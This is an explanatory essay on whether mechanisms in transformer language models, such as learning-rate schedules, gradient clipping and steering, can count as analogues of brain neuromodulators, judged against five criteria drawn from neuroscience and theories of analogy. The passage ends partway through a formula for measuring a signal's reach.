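# When does a mechanism in a language model count as neuromodulation?

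## What do neuromodulators do in a brain, and what does a language model compute?

In neuromodulation, signalling chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline change how neurons respond to their other inputs, or how the connections between neurons strengthen and weaken. Chemicals that act this way, rather than passing on a detailed message, are called neuromodulators. They play a part in attention, emotion and decision-making, and many antidepressants work by changing how long they stay between cells.

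A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its core is an artificial neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that takes its name and some of its vocabulary from neuroscience. Researchers have recently begun to describe some parts and controls of these models as forms of neuromodulation. Whether the word fits depends on what the chemicals called neuromodulators do in a brain and on what the network computes.

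### Fast and slow signals between neurons

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When those signals raise its voltage enough, it fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, down a long fibre called the axon. At most of the places where the axon passes on a signal, it forms a synapse, a tight contact with the next cell. The spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, which makes tiny packets of transmitter fuse with the cell's outer membrane and release their contents into the gap. Directly opposite, tens of nanometres away, are receptors that act as ion channels. They open when the transmitter binds to them, and charged particles flow through, raising or lowering the receiving cell's voltage. The whole sequence takes about 1 millisecond, and the signal stays between the two cells (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024, *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory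 volume transmission*). In the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, two transmitters carry most of these signals: glutamate, which generally pushes the receiving neuron towards firing, and GABA, which generally holds it back.

Neuromodulators mostly diffuse through the fluid between cells and act on whichever nearby cells have a receptor for them, a process called volume transmission. The axons that release dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin have swellings along their length, and most of these swellings face no partner cell. Özçete and colleagues report that only about 1% of dopamine swellings form anything like a synapse. In one region of the cortex, the average distance from a serotonin swelling to a serotonin receptor is around 8 micrometres, hundreds of times the distance across a synapse.

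The receptors differ too. Most receptors for neuromodulators are G protein-coupled receptors, which have no channel of their own. When the neuromodulator binds on the outside of the cell, the receptor activates a G protein inside it, which sets off a chain of reactions among messenger molecules. *Brainstem Modulation of Large-Scale Intrinsic Cortical Activity Correlations* (van den Brink, Pfeffer and Donner, 2019) describes effects ranging from a change in how well the cell's fast receptors conduct to a change in which genes the cell uses.

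Noradrenaline can raise a neuron's gain, the factor by which the neuron multiplies its input. If an increase in input normally makes a neuron fire 10 extra spikes a second, the same increase produces 20 when noradrenaline doubles the gain. If the input does not change, there are no extra spikes for the higher gain to multiply.

Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali (2025), in *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, put fast synaptic transmission at under a few milliseconds and neuromodulation at seconds to minutes or more, though neuroscientists still disagree about how slowly and diffusely modulators act. The same chemical can act as a fast transmitter or a modulator, depending on the receptor. Acetylcholine opens an ion channel when it binds to a nicotinic receptor, and serotonin does the same at the 5-HT3 receptor. Both chemicals act as fast transmitters at these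 receptors, but they work through G proteins at other receptors in the same brain.

### The ascending systems

In mammals, a few small groups of neurons deep in the brain supply most of the dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine that reaches the rest of it. Avery and Krichmar (2017), in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, put the size of these groups at thousands of neurons in a rodent and tens of thousands in a human. The neurons' axons branch extensively and run upwards from the brainstem and the base of the forebrain, which is why these groups are called "ascending systems".

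| Chemical | Where the main cell groups lie | What they reach |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain | Striatum, prefrontal cortex, amygdala, hippocampus |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus, in the brainstem | Nearly all of the forebrain except the basal ganglia |
| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei, in the brainstem | Cortex, ventral striatum, hippocampus, amygdala |
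| Acetylcholine | Basal forebrain, and two nuclei in the brainstem | Cortex, thalamus, basal ganglia, hypothalamus |

The basal ganglia are a set of structures deep in the brain involved in movement and choice, and the striatum is the largest of them. Van den Brink and colleagues count histamine, from the hypothalamus, as a fifth neuromodulatory system.

The same chemical can have opposite effects on two neighbouring cells because the cells have different receptors. Serotonin has 14 receptor subtypes and noradrenaline has 9, and some help to excite a neuron while others help to inhibit it. The rate of release also varies. Dopamine neurons usually fire between 0.2 and 10 spikes a second, but they occasionally fire a burst of 3 to 10 spikes in quick succession, and many neurons often burst together.

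### The crab's stomach

Tracing what a modulator does to every cell of a circuit is very hard in a mammal but feasible in a crab. Crabs chew their food inside the stomach, with teeth that muscles move back and forth. A cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion times the movements. In the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, it has 26 neurons, and 22 of them take part in one or both of two rhythms (Fickling, Cook and colleagues, 2025, *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*). One is a chewing rhythm with a cycle of 10 to 20 seconds. The other, the "pyloric" rhythm, repeats about once a second and filters the chewed food and moves it along. The ganglion keeps working in a dish after dissection, and physiologists have mapped its connections.

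When Eve Marder began to study this ganglion, most neuroscientists assumed that a circuit's wiring fixed its output. Her experiments showed that the circuit changed its activity in direct response to neuromodulators (Yevoo and Maffei, 2022, *Women in Neuroscience*).

In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), from her laboratory and a second one, measured the effect using recordings of the 13-neuron pyloric circuit from 426 crabs. They divided the recordings into 20-second stretches and sorted these by their pattern of spikes. In the normal pattern, three types of neuron fire bursts in turn, over and over. When the experimenters cut or blocked the single nerve that brings modulators to the ganglion, the neurons they tracked fired at about half their former rate, each cycle of the rhythm took about twice as long, and in many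 animals the rhythm broke down for long periods.

They then added one substance at a time to the bath around ganglia that had lost their natural supply of modulators. Without any added modulator, these ganglia showed the regular rhythm in 39% of the stretches. The share rose to 73% with red pigment-concentrating hormone (a small protein-like molecule, or peptide), to 69% with another peptide, proctolin, and to 78% with oxotremorine, a drug that activates one class of acetylcholine receptor. Serotonin lowered it to 27%. The regular rhythms under proctolin also differed measurably from those under every other modulator in the comparison.

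A neuromodulator can change a circuit's output without new wiring. In *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks*, Harris-Warrick explained how to neural-network researchers, mainly using recordings from the lobster's 14-neuron pyloric circuit. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (a relative of noradrenaline found in invertebrates) each produced a different rhythm in the circuit, and he traced the differences to three kinds of change.

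A modulator can determine which cells take part. Dopamine made one type of neuron burst on its own, silenced two others and made the rest fire steadily. A modulator can also change the strength of a connection, and in one case even its sign. Two of the pyloric neurons are connected by both an inhibitory synapse and a weak electrical link. Dopamine weakens the inhibition enough for the electrical link to dominate, so activity in one cell excites the other. Octopamine strengthens the inhibition, so the same activity suppresses the other cell. A modulator can also change how a cell responds to the same input. Harris-Warrick describes a neuron in which a short pulse of current normally causes a blip too weak to produce a spike. After stimulation of a sensory cell that releases serotonin and acetylcholine, an identical pulse set off a prolonged burst.

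Bathing a ganglion in a chemical is cruder than anything the animal does to itself, and it can have the opposite effect. *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons* (Blitz, 2023) describes a peptide that excites one of the pyloric neurons when an experimenter adds it to the dish, although the neuron that naturally releases the peptide inhibits that same cell because it also releases glutamate. The peptide's effect also depends on the crab's blood. Fickling and colleagues found that a low dose started the chewing rhythm only occasionally in salt water, more often in blood from an unfed crab, and most often in blood from a crab that had eaten an hour before. These complications don't change the main finding that one set of connections can produce many rhythms and that the chemical surroundings help determine which.

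### One token through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The example here follows the last token, "its", in the text "A crab has teeth in its" as the model computes what should come next.

The model begins by looking up "its" in a table and retrieving a list of numbers, a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from the company Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. At this point it is the same vector that "its" would get in any other sentence. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. If x stands for the vector at one position, a layer performs two updates:

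x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + feedforward(x)

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The layer uses the vector at each position to compute three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of "its" entry by entry with the key of every token so far, including its own, and sums the products, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The layer then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream of "its". If "crab" and "teeth" score highly, information from their positions makes up most of what the layer adds. Each layer does this many times in parallel, with different queries, keys and values. The next step, feedforward, is a small network that works on each position separately.

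Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points, two in each layer. The values of individual entries correlated strongly from one point to the next, above 0.8 even in the early layers, so each step preserves most of what is in the stream. When they artificially displaced the stream's vector in an early layer, the following layers tended to pull it back towards where it had started, but this did not happen when they displaced it in a late layer. They regard the displacement result as preliminary.

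After the last layer, the model compares the final vector for "its" with every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them here, and gives each a score. These scores are the logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities by the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three candidates, "stomach" with a logit of 2, "claws" with 1 and "shell" with 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Say it draws "stomach". That token joins the end of the text, and the whole procedure, called a forward pass, starts again for "stomach".

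The new pass does not have to repeat the work on the earlier tokens. A token's vectors don't depend on later tokens, so the keys and values for "A crab has teeth in its" stay the same, and the program stores them in memory in the key-value cache. Each new token adds one entry per layer to the cache, and all later tokens can use that entry through attention. An ordinary transformer carries only the text and this cache from one token to the next.

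A model's weights are the numbers in its lookup table and in all the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and logits. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text, and further rounds of training shape how it answers people. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, even during a long conversation. The same weights can produce a sonnet for one user and tax help for another. The crab's fixed connections also yield different outputs, and this resemblance is much of the reason people talk about neuromodulation in language models.

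Several methods change a model's output without changing its weights. Sampling temperature is a number used to divide all the logits before softmax. Lowering it concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens, while raising it spreads the probability out. A system prompt is text, usually written by a developer, that comes before the user's text and is processed as tokens in the same way. An activation direction is a vector in the model's internal activations (the residual stream, for instance) that corresponds to a concept, trait or state, such as formality or fear. Steering adds an activation direction, usually multiplied by a chosen strength, to those activations from outside while the model runs.

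## Which criteria separate an analogue from a metaphor?

### Loose comparisons

During training, a program measures how badly a network predicted a batch of text and computes a gradient, which lists the change to each weight that would reduce the error fastest. A learning-rate schedule sets the size of the steps over the course of training, usually following a curve that engineers choose beforehand. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient that exceeds a certain size, so that one odd batch can't change the weights too much. In *Position Paper*, Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) liken learning-rate schedules to noradrenaline and acetylcholine, and gradient clipping to serotonin, which in their account damps the brain's reactions to short-lived fluctuations.

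They also give a table of eleven rows that pairs brain chemicals with techniques from deep learning. These are eight of the rows:

| Chemical | Proposed counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|
| Dopamine, opioid peptides, substance P | Prediction-error signals in reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Acetylcholine, noradrenaline | A variable "temperature" inside attention |
| Serotonin | How heavily later rewards count, and thresholds for decisions |
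| Nitric oxide | A spreading field that changes learning rates locally |
| Oxytocin, vasopressin | Rewards that encourage several programs to cooperate |
| ATP, the cell's energy carrier | A limited budget for computation |
| Glutamate | Ordinary excitatory weights and activations |
| GABA, glycine | Inhibitory connections and competition between units |

Glutamate and GABA carry most of the fast signals in the cortex, so a list that includes them can match almost anything in a network to a chemical. Li, Milling and colleagues intend the table to stimulate research, and they acknowledge the gaps. Existing learning-rate schedules follow a preset rule regardless of the network's state, and gradient clipping is an external constraint that applies only during training.

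Li, Xu and Kane (2025) argue in *Neuro-Vesicles* that nearly everything deep-learning researchers call neuromodulation is just another term in the network's ordinary arithmetic: a factor that scales activations, a number added to them, a mask over attention, or a second network that generates weights. These terms change on the same time scale as the rest of the network and are trained with the same gradient.

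The objection that a mechanism is only arithmetic has little force, because noradrenaline's effect on a neuron's gain is itself a kind of multiplication. The objection about time scale is more serious, because a factor that the network recomputes for every input has a different function from one that stays the same across many inputs.

### What makes an analogy good

*Models and analogies in science* (Hesse, 1966) sets out conditions for a sound scientific analogy, using a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between two things, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of whatever nobody has checked yet. Benjamin Franklin's positive analogy in 1749 was a list of twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory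 electricity, including its colour, crooked path and conduction by metals. He knew that metal points attract laboratory electricity but not whether they attract lightning, so this property belonged to the neutral analogy, and he called for an experiment.

Such experiments can also reveal differences. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen, but its neutral analogies turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

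Hesse required the features on each side of an analogy to be causally related to one another, so counting similarities was not enough. She held that an analogy fails if one side lacks a property essential to how the original works causally. For example, physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, and much of the theory of flow depends on the fluid being conserved. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy was no longer acceptable by Hesse's standard. Her critics reply that which properties are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A box has a third dimension that a rectangle lacks, but a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter can still guess that the cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area.

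The psychologist Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, studied how people understand a sentence such as "an electric battery is like a reservoir". Both store potential energy and release it to power something. Their differences in size, shape, colour and substance don't weaken the comparison, and it would be no stronger if both were cylinders. In Gentner's theory, an analogy carries over relations between things, favouring those that belong to a connected system, and drops the things' attributes. When people compare the atom to the solar system, they keep "the sun is more massive than the planet", because mass, attraction and orbit constrain one another, and they drop "the sun is hotter than the planet".

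Gentner calls a comparison based on shared attributes but no shared relations a "mere appearance match", such as saying that a sunflower looks like the sun. This is roughly what people mean when they dismiss a comparison as only a metaphor, though Gentner counts most metaphors as analogies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, researchers concluded from experiments that surface features remind people of earlier cases more than shared relations do, although others later disputed this. Language model researchers already use terms such as "neurons" and "attention", so surface similarities to the brain are easy to find.

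Shared relations can be trivial too, so an analogy needs relations that matter to its conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

### Why chemistry can drop out

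A mechanism in a language model is a functional analogue of a neuromodulator if it does the same job. Dopamine is a molecule that drifts through fluid and binds to a G protein-coupled receptor, but a functional analogue doesn't have to share these physical details. A language model has no fluid or receptors, and if that ruled out an analogue, it would also rule out every other comparison between a brain and a program, including the one between a synapse and a weight.

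Dopamine reaches many cells because it diffuses, and its effects last because the reactions inside the cell are slow, so the chemistry does matter in the brain. Diffusion matters to this comparison because it lets one signal reach many places. A program can do the same by using one number in many calculations. If it doesn't, that lack of reach counts against the comparison, but the absence of diffusion itself does not.

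The causal role can't be dropped in the same way. Suppose a signal in a network is labelled "serotonin" and rises and falls over a day as serotonin does, but only passes a word from one position to the next. The signal lacks everything that made the comparison with serotonin worth making, much as conservation was missing from heat.

### Neuroscientists' definitions

The term "neuromodulator" has no exact definition, according to Lockhofen and Mulert (2021) in *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention*. They quote an earlier description of neuromodulators as any kind of neurotransmission that is "not directly excitatory […] or inhibitory". *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions* reports a similar view from Nadim and Bucher, that a modulator binding to its receptors alters how signals pass through a region of the brain but does not directly trigger excitation or inhibition. *Beyond neurotransmission*,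 edited by Katz (1999), deals with signals that change the properties of other neurons or synapses instead of conveying excitation or inhibition.

The definition is negative for a historical reason. According to *Neuromodulatory systems* (Werner and Mitterauer, 2013), the notion of neuromodulation arose from various observations that transmission at individual synapses could not explain.

*Neuromodulation and a Reconceptualization of Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes modulators that raise or lower a neuron's voltage and so change how readily it responds to input. A modulator can therefore push a cell towards firing, but the effect is indirect because the cell's other inputs still largely determine when it fires and what its firing represents. In terms that don't depend on voltage, a driving input determines what a unit's output represents, while a modulatory input changes how strongly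 or in what manner the unit responds to its driving input.

Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe (2025) instead define neuromodulators by four features in *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*. Specific groups of neurons typically produce them, those neurons project diffusely through the nervous system, the modulators' effects usually last longer, and they alter how the receiving neurons respond to neurotransmitters. The words "typically" and "usually" make this list more a description than a test.

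The same paper also helps clarify what "alter" can mean. Guarino and colleagues collected 30 published voltage recordings from seven types of neuron, some under normal conditions and some under one of five neuromodulators, and fitted a simple mathematical model of a neuron to each. In these models, the modulators either changed the pattern in which a neuron fired, which they call "switching", or strengthened or weakened the existing pattern, which they call "scaling". Thirty recordings read off printed figures are limited evidence that modulators have only these two kinds of effect. Still, the result is a reason not to equate modulation with gain, which covers only scaling.

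Definitions also differ on speed. *Neuromodulation* (2017), an entry in ModelDB, a database of neuron models, defines a neuromodulator as a neurotransmitter that acts on a time scale longer than 200 milliseconds. Werner and Mitterauer apply the term to all processes that affect synaptic transmission, on time scales from milliseconds to many seconds, including processes in the brain's non-neuronal cells and in the fluid between cells. They also distinguish extrinsic modulation, which comes from outside a circuit, from intrinsic modulation, in which some of the circuit's own neurons release the modulator.

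None of these definitions can sort chemicals into fixed categories, because a chemical's role depends on the receptor. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* describes both G protein-coupled receptors and ion channels for glutamate, the standard example of a fast transmitter. We therefore have to score a particular action of a chemical, and likewise a particular use of a mechanism in a language model.

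### The five criteria

Five criteria cover the roles in these definitions, together with two that Li, Milling and colleagues stress:

1. Broadcast: one common signal reaches many different parts of the system.
2. Persistence: the signal changes slowly compared with the computation it affects.
3. Modulation: the signal alters the processing of other inputs and does not supply the content of the output.
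4. State-dependence: the system's own condition sets the level of the signal.
5. Plasticity: the signal affects whether, where or how much the system learns.

The broadcast criterion requires a specific source and a diffuse spread, the first two features that Guarino and colleagues list. It rules out a signal with a single destination, such as a weight that links one unit to another. The signal need not have the same effect everywhere, because serotonin can excite one cell and inhibit its neighbour.

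Persistence has to be measured relative to a system's faster signals, since a computer can run the same calculation in a millisecond or a minute. ModelDB's limit of 200 milliseconds is about 200 times as long as a fast synaptic signal takes, which gives a rough idea of the ratio in a brain, though an analogue need not match it exactly. The criterion rules out quantities that a network recomputes at each step and then discards, like the scores that one attention query produces.

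The modulation criterion restates in positive terms the "not directly excitatory" formula that Lockhofen and Mulert quote, and it rules out signals that act as messages. For example, if a network moves information about the word "crab" from one position to another and the output is then about crabs, the signal drove the output, so it fails the criterion.

The criterion of state-dependence comes from how the brain uses these chemicals, and none of the definitions quoted above includes it. Li, Milling and colleagues require in their own proposal that the network's state govern the release of every artificial neurotransmitter. A parameter that only an outside operator adjusts, or that follows a fixed schedule, fails the criterion.

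Plasticity also has a place in neuroscience, since Lockhofen and Mulert include changes to short-term and long-term plasticity among the effects of neuromodulators. Li, Milling and colleagues write the idea as a "three-factor" rule:

Δw ∝ f(pre, post) × M

Here Δw is the change in the connection between two neurons, f(pre, post) depends on the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and M is the level of the modulator. If M is zero, the connection doesn't change, however active the two neurons are. If M doubles, every connection changes twice as much, but the activity of each pair still determines which connections change. M scales learning as gain scales a response. The plasticity criterion rules out signals that affect only the current output.

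### Trying the criteria on dopamine and glutamate

A signal passes a criterion if the description holds in the system's normal operation. It gets a partial score if the description holds only weakly, only under some conditions or only for a small part of the system, and it fails if the description does not hold. An untested criterion gets no score and stays in the neutral analogy.

Criteria for neuromodulation would be no use if dopamine did badly on them or if fast glutamate transmission did well.

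| Criterion | Dopamine | Fast glutamate transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Pass | Fail |
| Persistence | Pass | Fail |
| Modulation | Pass | Fail |
| State-dependence | Pass | Partial |
| Plasticity | Pass | Partial |

Small groups of dopamine cells reach large parts of the brain. Zhang and colleagues class dopamine among the slow signals, though its brief bursts fit the criterion of persistence less well than its background level does. Dopamine release depends on how an outcome compares with what the animal expected, so the animal's own condition helps determine it.

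Li, Milling and colleagues cite an experiment on rats that bears on both modulation and plasticity. Saunders and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in the rats' midbrains while presenting a previously meaningless cue. The rats received no reward, but the cue acquired motivational value and they began to approach it. The cue was what the rats learned about, and the dopamine signal affected whether they learned.

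Fast glutamate transmission stays between two cells, lasts about a millisecond and carries the detailed signal itself, so it fails the first three criteria. It partly meets the other two, state-dependence and plasticity. Glutamate release depends on the sending cell's activity, which is a tiny part of the brain's state. Glutamate also helps synapses change by opening NMDA receptors, which let in the calcium that starts the process. But this contributes to the two-neuron part of the three-factor rule, at one synapse, and does not set the rate of learning elsewhere. Almost any signal inside a brain or a network can partly meet these two criteria, so they are poor evidence on their own.

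### A checklist or a profile?

One way to use the five criteria is to count a mechanism as a neuromodulator only if it meets all of them. This makes the label hard to abuse, because a mechanism can nearly always be found to meet at least one criterion, as the table of chemicals and techniques shows. A strict checklist also guards against counting similarities regardless of their relevance, a fault that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in simple rules for analogies.

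This standard is wrong for a language model because it would exclude much of what neuroscientists study as neuromodulation. When an experimenter adds dopamine to the dish around a crab's ganglion, the animal's condition does not set the dose, so the dopamine fails the state-dependence criterion, yet it still reorganises the ganglion's rhythm. The circuit doesn't have to learn anything for this to happen, either. Lockhofen and Mulert report that acetylcholine has precise, short-lived activity linked to cue detection as well as slow background activity, and that its projections are more spatially specific than researchers used to believe. Acetylcholine is therefore a doubtful case for both broadcast and persistence.

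The alternative to a yes-or-no checklist is a profile, which scores each criterion separately. Learning-rate schedules and gradient clipping show what the profile adds. A learning-rate schedule applies a common number to the changes in all the weights (broadcast), and that number barely moves from one step to the next (persistence). It adjusts how much the network learns from the gradient without determining what it learns (modulation and plasticity). It fails on state-dependence because the schedule is set before training begins. Gradient clipping, in its usual form, also scales down all the changes by a common factor without altering their direction, but its profile differs on two criteria. It earns a partial score for state-dependence because the size of the network's current gradient triggers it, and it fails on persistence because nothing carries over from one step to the next. A checklist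 would reject both devices without showing that they fall short in different ways. Both profiles apply only to training, since neither device does anything when a finished model answers a question.

So the comparisons by Li, Milling and colleagues are less loose than they look, at least for these two devices. But a mechanism that passes four of the five criteria is not always close to being a neuromodulator, because it matters which one it fails. For example, a hungry person's recurring thought about a particular bakery could plausibly pass on broadcast, persistence, state-dependence and plasticity. The thought is available to speech, planning and movement, it lasts for an hour, hunger sets its strength, and it affects what the person remembers of the streets on the way. Yet no neuroscientist would call it a neuromodulator, because it is a detailed message about a bakery.

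The profile is the better choice, provided that a signal must pass on modulation before the word applies. The definitions disagree about speed, spread and source, but those in Lockhofen and Mulert, Katz, and Guarino and colleagues all distinguish changing a response from conveying the signal that triggers it. ModelDB's entry begins with a time limit, but it also describes cells becoming more or less excitable in response to their ongoing glutamate and GABA inputs. In Hesse's terms, modulation is the essential property, and an analogy without it fails, as the fluid theory of heat did. If a signal gets a partial score, it modulates but also supplies some content, and the comparison holds only for the modulatory part of its effect.

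## How widely and for how long must the signal act?

The broadcast and persistence criteria both come from volume transmission, but they should be less strict than the simplest picture of it implies, because neuroscientists have since found that much of that picture is wrong. In it, a small group of neurons releases a chemical that drifts through the whole brain, does much the same thing everywhere, and rises and falls slowly. An analogue that matched this picture would have to act on every part of a language model in the same way and could never change quickly.

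### Where dopamine comes out

Dopamine axons branch so densely in the striatum that they fill about 3% of its volume, but most of their swellings may release very little. Özçete and colleagues report that about three quarters of the swellings that contain packets of transmitter have no detectable amount of the proteins that organise a release site. Dopamine therefore enters the surrounding fluid at scattered points. Its concentration must be hundreds of millimolar at the mouth of an opening packet, but it probably falls at least a hundred-thousandfold, to nanomolar levels, within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres.

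Release is also fast. A spike raises the local dopamine level within milliseconds, and some dopamine receptors produce a response within tens of milliseconds. This delay reflects the speed of the G protein reactions inside the receiving cell. Probes that collect fluid from a large volume over a long time show a constant background dopamine level of about 2 nanomolar, but Özçete and colleagues think the probes are averaging over many brief, local pulses.

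They also warn against defining volume transmission by its delay or by the low specificity of the information it carries, because synaptic transmission can have both features. Fast transmitters can spread too. Glutamate and GABA sometimes leak out of a synapse and activate receptors some distance away. Acetylcholine in the striatum can make dopamine axons fire within a few milliseconds, although the axons that release it touch dopamine axons no more often than chance would predict.

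Dopamine release may be even more targeted. In *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*, Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grew mouse dopamine neurons alongside other neurons on a film of sensors that change brightness when dopamine is present. In a typical field of view, about 34% of the swellings on the dopamine neurons' axons released dopamine, in spots roughly 2.4 micrometres across. The swellings that did so lay against the cell body or receiving branches of another neuron. Around swellings without such a neighbour, the sensors detected little dopamine, and it arrived seconds later, probably from active sites nearby. The axons also tended to lie closer to cells that make the D1 dopamine receptor. For these cells, 97% of the stained area of their nuclei lay within 2 micrometres of a dopamine axon, compared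 with 56% for cells in general.

This is hard to reconcile with the view of Özçete and colleagues, who think synapses are too rare to be where dopamine signalling happens, since they occur at only about 1% of swellings. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a contact, because "synapse-like" is a looser category than "synapse". Bulumulla and colleagues also acknowledge that neurons in a dish form synapses unusually readily. But they also found clusters of dopamine receptors close to dopamine swellings in intact tissue, in three brain regions.

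On either account, one dopamine neuron acts on a great many cells because its axon has so many branches. The accounts differ on how much of the signal's spread is due to these branches and how much to diffusion. This difference doesn't affect the broadcast criterion, which requires only that one signal reach many places.

### A test of acetylcholine in a simulated cortex

Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) compared synaptic and volume release in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*. They simulated 163,528 neurons from the touch area of a young rat's cortex and set them firing together in a slow rhythm of about two cycles a second, as in deep sleep. Then they activated the incoming acetylcholine fibres for two seconds. Each release site affected only the neuron it touched in the synaptic version of the model, but everything within 5 micrometres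 in the volume version. An average fibre reached 301 neurons in the synaptic version and 7,105 in the volume version.

Acetylcholine breaks up slow rhythms in a real cortex, and it did so in both versions. Synaptic release cut the power of the slow rhythm by 68%. Volume release cut it by 78% when a tenth of the fibres were active and by 99% when nine tenths were. At nine tenths, the rhythm disappeared more completely and for longer than experimenters have observed in animals. Colangelo and colleagues conclude that the timing of acetylcholine's effects in the cortex fits synaptic release, or weak volume release, better than strong volume release.

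A simulation alone can't settle this. The model does not explicitly include the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, which may make its simulated volume release too strong. Its decay times, 241 milliseconds for synaptic release and 609 for volume release, were inputs taken from earlier recordings rather than results. Still, even the synaptic decay time is more than two hundred times as long as a fast synaptic signal takes, so acetylcholine released at synapses can outlast the signals it modulates.

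### Subgroups with different targets

A modulatory nucleus (a cluster of neurons such as the locus coeruleus) could send one signal throughout the brain or different signals to different regions. *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* (Breton-Provencher, Drummond and Sur, 2021) reports that neuroscientists long treated the locus coeruleus as uniform and assumed that it released noradrenaline evenly across the brain.

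In the most detailed map so far, most noradrenaline neurons of the locus coeruleus spread widely, but largely within one part of the nervous system. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, traced 132 of these neurons in mice from end to end. The axons had an average total length of 34 centimetres, and the longest reached 70, which they believe is the longest reported for a mouse neuron. Neurons near the top of the nucleus mainly supplied the forebrain, and those near the bottom mainly supplied the hindbrain and spinal cord. Within its territory, each axon spread through a large volume, with no clear sign of connecting preferentially to particular targets.

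The subgroups also differ in when they fire. Su and colleagues recorded from mice that chose between two water spouts whose chances of giving a reward kept changing. Neurons projecting to the cortex responded to the difference between the reward a mouse expected and the one it got. Neurons lower in the nucleus had higher background activity when the mouse ignored the cue to choose. But 240 of the 241 neurons fired more just after that cue, so the nucleus sends a common signal as well as more local ones.

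In rats, subgroups of noradrenaline neurons can have unrelated effects on behaviour. *Functional dichotomy in spinal- vs prefrontal-projecting locus coeruleus modules* (Hirschberg, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that artificially activating only the neurons that project to the spinal cord reduced the rats' responses to pain. Activating only those that project to the prefrontal cortex produced aversion.

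Serotonin neurons are similarly divided. Adams, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *System-level synchronization and subtype-specific modules govern brain-wide serotonin axon innervation*, measured gene activity in 8,189 of them at eight stages of mouse development. They could already recognise the adult subtypes in embryos about five days before birth. They reject the older idea that serotonin axons simply fill whatever space is available, but still think serotonin signalling relies largely on volume transmission.

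Dopamine isn't uniform even within the striatum. *Acetylcholine waves and dopamine release in the striatum* describes earlier recordings of dopamine waves crossing the striatum. The waves travelled in one direction during one kind of learning and in the opposite direction when rewards arrived in another kind. *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum* reports that the timing of dopamine release differs markedly between the upper and lower striatum.

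Serotonin can have opposite effects on two inputs to a single neuron. In one region of the brainstem, it strengthens a neuron's input from several senses and weakens the same neuron's input from the ear, according to an experiment that Zhang and colleagues review.

As in the simple picture, one neuromodulatory signal has many targets, its effects depend on the targets' receptors, and those effects outlast the fast computation. But the effects are not always uniform, and release is not always slow. A signal in a language model can therefore meet the broadcast criterion even if it reaches only some of the layers or affects them in opposite ways, and it can meet the persistence criterion even if it appears suddenly, as long as its effect lasts.

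### Measuring reach

A transformer's computation divides into sites, one for each layer at each token position. A model with 40 layers that reads 1,000 tokens has 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 sites. The reach of a signal is the share of these sites whose processing changes when the signal changes and the text stays the same:

reach = (number of sites whose processing changes) / (layers × positions)

With 40 layers and 1,000 positions, a signal that changes the processing in 30 layers at 800 positions affects 24,000 of the 40,000 sites, so its reach is 60%. A signal that changes one layer at every position has a reach of 2.5%, and one that changes every layer at one position has a reach of 0.1%. Reporting layers and positions separately helps because a signal can be widespread in one and narrow in the other.

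It is also important to measure the right thing at each site. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, so a vector that is in the stream at layer 20 will usually still be there at layer 21, even if layer 21 ignores it. Comparing the streams would count such a vector as an effect wherever it went. The better comparison is between updates, meaning what each layer adds to the stream. If u is a site's update when the signal is at its usual level and u′ is the update when the signal is changed, the site counts if

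‖u′ − u‖ / ‖u‖ > θ

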